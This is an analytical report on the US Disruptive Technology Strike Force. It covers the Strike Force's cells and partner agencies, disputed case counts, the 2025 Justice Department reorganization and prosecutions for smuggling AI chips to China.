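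This is weak evidence that enforcement improved. BIS chooses the categories and counts the cases itself, and it has not published the full lists. A case needs to meet only one of the three tests. BIS also made the measure part of its managers' annual performance plans, which gives them a reason to interpret the categories broadly.

The percentage could also rise without any additional priority cases. An office with 100 cases, 70 of them priorities, can reach 85% by dropping 18 of the others. That might be a sensible use of its agents' time, and it is roughly what Axelrod wanted, but the percentage doesn't measure whether the office stopped more illegal exports.

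### Turning intelligence into evidence

A cell can use intelligence to decide where to look, but prosecutors often can't show it to a jury. For example, an intelligence agency might intercept a message in which a company in Hong Kong promises AI chips to a Chinese military laboratory. If prosecutors use the message in court, the defense can ask how the government got it, and the answer might reveal a source or method that the agency still needs.

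The usual solution is to use the message only as a lead and look for other evidence of the same facts. Agents can request bank records, interview the American seller and, if they can justify a warrant with unclassified information, search the buyer's emails. This can fail if the only good evidence is abroad or if the intercepted message is the only proof that the defendant knew where the chips were going.

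Prosecutors who don't use the intelligence at trial may still have to disclose it, because they must give the defense material that could help it. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge review classified material privately and approve a summary in its place, as long as the defendant can still mount substantially the same defense. If the judge decides that the defense needs the original and the government refuses to disclose it, the judge can dismiss the charges. This is probably one reason local prosecutors have to contact NSD's export section before they approach an intelligence agency.

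Intelligence is easier to use in an Entity List nomination than in a criminal trial, because officials from several agencies consider the nomination without a jury. The list may therefore be especially useful against foreign companies whose staff the United States is unlikely to arrest.

Even cases that involve no secrets need someone to explain the technology. In 2025, BIS had 33 engineers and other technical staff to determine whether items needed a license, compared with about 150 criminal investigators. The technical staff give explanations that help agents obtain warrants, and they can testify at trial about why an item was controlled.

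## The 2024 expansion and what has happened since

Olsen and Axelrod announced three new cells and a new partner agency at the Phoenix summit of 7 and 8 February 2024, according to the Department of Justice. The administration that created the Strike Force left office a year later. The agencies have continued to bring AI chip cases jointly, but officials have largely stopped using the Strike Force's name.

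### Three more cells and a fifth agency

The new cells belong to the US Attorney's Offices for eastern North Carolina, western Texas and southern Georgia. According to the Department of Justice's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024), they were added to put the Strike Force where critical technology industries are located. Officials didn't name the industries, but each district has plausible candidates. Western Texas includes Austin, where several companies make or design chips. Southern Georgia includes the port of Savannah and the aircraft maker Gulfstream, and eastern North Carolina includes Raleigh, a center of technology research.

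North Carolina was the only new state in the expansion. The Strike Force already had cells in Dallas, Houston and Atlanta, so it now covered three of the four federal districts in Texas and two of the three in Georgia. The number of districts without a cell fell from 80 to 77, out of 94.

The 2024 expansion added the Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), the investigative arm of the Defense Department's Inspector General. Officials call it the fifth agency, after the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI). That count excludes the US Attorney's Offices, although every cell belongs to one.

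Officials said they added DCIS to protect defense industry technology. Its agents investigate crimes that affect the Defense Department, such as fraud by contractors, so they presumably know the companies that make military equipment and how they handle sensitive designs. That knowledge could help in cases like one from the month of the summit, in which prosecutors accused Chenguang Gong, a California engineer, of transferring more than 3,600 files from his employer, including blueprints for missile-detection technology. The department's summary of the case doesn't indicate whether DCIS worked on it.

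DCIS has since taken an interest in AI chips too. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Jason Sargenski, who runs DCIS's southeastern field office, said these chips play a critical role in military AI.

Agencies can work on Strike Force cases without being formal members. NASA's Inspector General and Customs and Border Protection helped with prosecutions that the Strike Force announced in September 2024, according to the New York Law Journal.

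### Why the official counts differ

Officials have given the Strike Force's size as 12, 14, 15 and 17. Most of the discrepancy comes from mixing counts of regions with counts of offices, since New York and Washington each have two offices.

| What is counted | At the launch | Added in 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan regions | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| US Attorney's Offices, each with its own cell | 14 | 3 | 17 |

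BIS used the second count when it reported growth "from 14 to 17 locations".

In its account of the summit, the Department of Justice mentioned one-year reports from "all 15 of the local cells", but there were 14 cells before the expansion and 17 after it. The department has not explained the figure. The writer may have counted regions instead of cells, but the total of 15 regions includes the three new ones, whose teams officials had only just announced and could hardly have reported on a year's work. Perhaps one of the new cells had started early.

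### Cases and denial orders

In its first year the Strike Force produced charges in 14 criminal cases. Seven concerned exports to Russia, four to China and three to Iran. By the anniversary, the Department of Justice had reported only one guilty plea, from Kristina Puzyreva, a Canadian who admitted to a money laundering conspiracy in a scheme to send drone and missile components to Russia.

BIS later reported 15 cases for calendar year 2024 and 26 since the launch, which leaves 11 for 2023. The first year ran into February 2024, so the other three of its 14 cases would date from the first weeks of 2024 and be counted in both periods.

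The Justice Department's list fits that arithmetic only if one doubtful date is correct. It gives January 2023, before the Strike Force existed, as the date of charges against four Chinese nationals accused of smuggling drone and missile parts to Iran. BIS lists what appears to be the same case among its 2024 actions. If BIS is right, the Justice Department's list contains ten cases from 2023 and four from 2024, and the totals are off by one. BIS didn't say which 26 cases it counted, so outsiders can't check.

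The strike force's 26 cases in just under two years average about 1.5 for each of its 17 cells, but they were unevenly distributed. Four of the seven Russian cases in the first year had a connection to Brooklyn. Three involved defendants who lived or did business there, and the US Attorney's Office in Brooklyn charged Bogonikolos. The published totals don't break down the cases by cell, so it is unclear whether the three cells added in 2024 brought any of them.

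With so few cases, a typical cell probably had little to announce in a given year. That isn't necessarily a sign of failure, since one procurement network can take years to investigate and may matter more than several small smugglers.

The Strike Force also reported temporary denial orders against 29 entities in its first year, including airlines, freight forwarders and defense companies. Ten months later, in December 2024, Axelrod put the number at "nearly 30". Either he was repeating the old figure or the Strike Force had issued almost no new orders since. BIS as a whole remained active, and Axelrod said its totals for the previous two years were the highest in its history.

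### The claim of a 50% increase

Axelrod gave the only official estimate of the Strike Force's effect on prosecutions. He said the Strike Force had publicly charged 25 cases, 50% more "such actions" than in the prior two years.

An increase of 50% to 25 cases implies a baseline of about 17. Axelrod didn't give that number or explain which cases it included. It's also uncertain which two years he meant, because in the same speech he dated the launch to February 2022, a year too early.

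If he measured from the real launch date, the claim may slightly understate the increase. The 25 cases took about 22 months, while the baseline covered 24 months. At the same pace, the Strike Force would have reached 27 or 28 cases in two years, about 65% more than in the baseline period.

Other problems could instead make the increase look too large. The Strike Force's total includes trade secret thefts, three of them in the first year alone, which are not strictly export cases. If the baseline excluded such thefts, a fair comparison would be at most 22 cases against 17, an increase of about 30%.

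Relabeling could also explain part of the increase. Several of the early investigations began before the launch. Prosecutors might have brought those cases in 2023 anyway, but they were counted as the Strike Force's work once they were labeled as its cases.

The war in Ukraine is probably the most important alternative explanation. The United States imposed broad restrictions on exports to Russia in early 2022, so many of the later shipments would have been legal for about half of the baseline period. Half of the first-year cases concerned Russia. Prosecutors would likely have brought more export cases after 2022 even if they had not been organized into cells.

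A better test would compare districts that had cells with similar districts that didn't, before and after February 2023. The 50% figure is decent evidence that the number of cases rose, but without that comparison it only weakly supports the claim that the Strike Force caused the increase.

### What changed in February 2025

Pamela Bondi became Attorney General on 5 February 2025 and reorganized much of the Justice Department's national security work the same day. In a memo on eliminating cartels, she disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture and two groups that dealt with foreign corruption, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2025) asking her to reconsider. *Bondi Scraps Anti-Corruption Unit*, published by ACAMS moneylaundering.com, quotes her instructions for the lawyers to return to their earlier posts and for the money and staff time to go to fighting cartels.

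This meant the Strike Force's cells lost a close partner, though they kept the agents and prosecutors who had done the local work. KleptoCapture, which also pursued Russian oligarchs, according to VOA, had worked with the Strike Force on all seven of its Russian cases in the first year.

Bondi disbanded NSD's Corporate Enforcement Unit in a separate memo on charging policy, according to Latham & Watkins' *New Justice Department Guidance Reinforces Trump Priorities* (2025). Two years earlier, the department had promised NSD more than 25 new prosecutors for sanctions, export and similar cases, and its first chief counsel for corporate enforcement (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2025). Losing the unit probably affected the cells less than it affected large corporate investigations, since the department's summaries of the first 14 cases describe charges against individuals. Prosecutors can still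 charge companies without the unit, and a Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling AI chips in October 2025.

The same memo, the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), still lists "hostile nation states" among the threats facing the country. Bondi was therefore moving resources toward cartels and immigration while still recognizing the threat that the Strike Force was meant to address.

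Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also reported that the department had directed NSD's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. The directive seems to have concerned only people who act for foreign governments without registering, an area the section also handles. The section's lawyers have continued to prosecute export crimes. If the directive had applied to exports, the cells would have lost the specialist lawyers who work on their criminal cases.

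The Strike Force survived the reorganization at least until September 2025, when the New York Law Journal described it as still in operation. The journal reported that in April officials had credited it with charges against Iranians accused of seeking American parts for drones. It also quoted an observer at a BIS conference who said of the new enforcement priorities that China was "hot, Russia not so much." If the observer is right, the cells would have to replace their Russia cases, which had been their largest group.

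### The AI chip cases

Many of the replacements have involved AI chips. Prosecutors in Los Angeles had already charged two Chinese nationals with illegally exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Five larger or better documented cases followed between November 2025 and October 2026.

| Federal district | Announced | What prosecutors alleged | Investigating agencies in the announcement | Known cell |
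|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Florida (Tampa) | November 2025 | Four people sent 400 Nvidia chips to China and tried to send more | HSI, DCIS, BIS | No |
| Southern Texas (Houston) | December 2025 | A network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips | BIS, HSI, FBI | Yes |
| Southern New York (Manhattan) | March 2026 | A company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of a scheme to divert them to China | FBI, BIS | Yes |
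| Northern Georgia (Atlanta) | March 2026 | Three people tried to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies | BIS, DCIS, HSI, FBI | Yes |
| Central California (Los Angeles) | October 2026 | A business owner smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers | FBI, DCIS, BIS | Yes |

The Atlanta case comes closest to the 2024 design. All four investigating agencies took part, and a local prosecutor worked with a trial attorney from NSD's export section. According to the Department of Justice, the alleged conspiracy began in May 2023, three months after the Strike Force's launch, and prosecutors filed complaints almost three years later. The companies involved had stopped the purchases well before that. A California server company noticed that nobody from the supposed Thai buyer was copied on an email about the buyer's order, worth about $170 million. The chipmaker then tried and failed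 to confirm who would use the chips in Thailand.

The Houston team drew on agents from other cities. In an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, Houston prosecutors worked with BIS and HSI agents from Dallas and FBI agents from New York and Washington, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A team drawn only from Houston would have had trouble with this case, because one defendant ran a company in Virginia, another lived in Brooklyn, and workers allegedly relabeled the chips at several American warehouses.

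The Manhattan case shows how a BIS inspection can contribute to a prosecution. Commerce officials planned to check servers that the Southeast Asian company claimed to have in a warehouse. Before they arrived, the broker Ting-Wei Sun and another man allegedly prepared nonworking replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. Surveillance cameras recorded them, and the Department of Justice published the images with the indictment. The FBI and BIS investigated, but HSI and DCIS aren't listed as investigators, so even a large AI chip case in a district with a cell doesn't necessarily involve every member.

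The Middle District of Florida is the most useful comparison because it had no announced cell. Its case still looked much like the others. HSI, DCIS and BIS investigated, and an NSD attorney joined two local prosecutors, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Agents also stopped two of the four shipments. The case shows that agencies can assemble this kind of team without a standing cell in the district. But one case can't show that cells make no difference, since it is unclear how many leads in Tampa went nowhere or whether the Miami cell helped.

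DCIS appears in three of the five cases, in Tampa, Atlanta and Los Angeles. It therefore seems to have stayed involved since it was added in 2024, whether because of the Strike Force or because the Defense Department has its own interest in AI chips.

### How the cases have turned out

In the Manhattan case, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which cites a court filing of 9 October. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, denies the charges. The third defendant, Steven Chang, remains at large in Taiwan.

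Sun's plea may help the case against Liaw. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes an agreement that requires Sun to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. It dates the agreement to 12 November, which is hard to reconcile with the reports from October. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and a judge will sentence Sun that September.

In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, two months before the department announced the operation. The Los Angeles defendant, Greg Lui, was not arrested until 1 October 2026. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants across five AI chip prosecutions. It found guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but didn't identify the case that ruling came from.

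### Whether the Strike Force still exists

The Justice Department did not mention the Strike Force when it announced the Tampa, Houston, Manhattan and Atlanta cases. There appears to be no public record of a successor, a new name or any cells beyond the 17. The latest known official credit to the Strike Force is from April 2025.

The silence has several possible explanations. Officials may have ended the Strike Force without announcing it. They may have kept it but dropped a name that they associate with the previous administration. Or the cells may still meet while press officers credit the agencies individually. The department has archived its pages on the summit and the first year with a warning that the information may be outdated, but it probably did the same with many other announcements from before 2025.

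Bondi ended KleptoCapture by name and in writing, and no similar order about the Strike Force appears to be public. This is some evidence that the Strike Force has not been abolished, but the evidence is limited because officials could probably let the group lapse without an order. They could stop holding summits and publishing totals while the same agents and prosecutors continued to work together.
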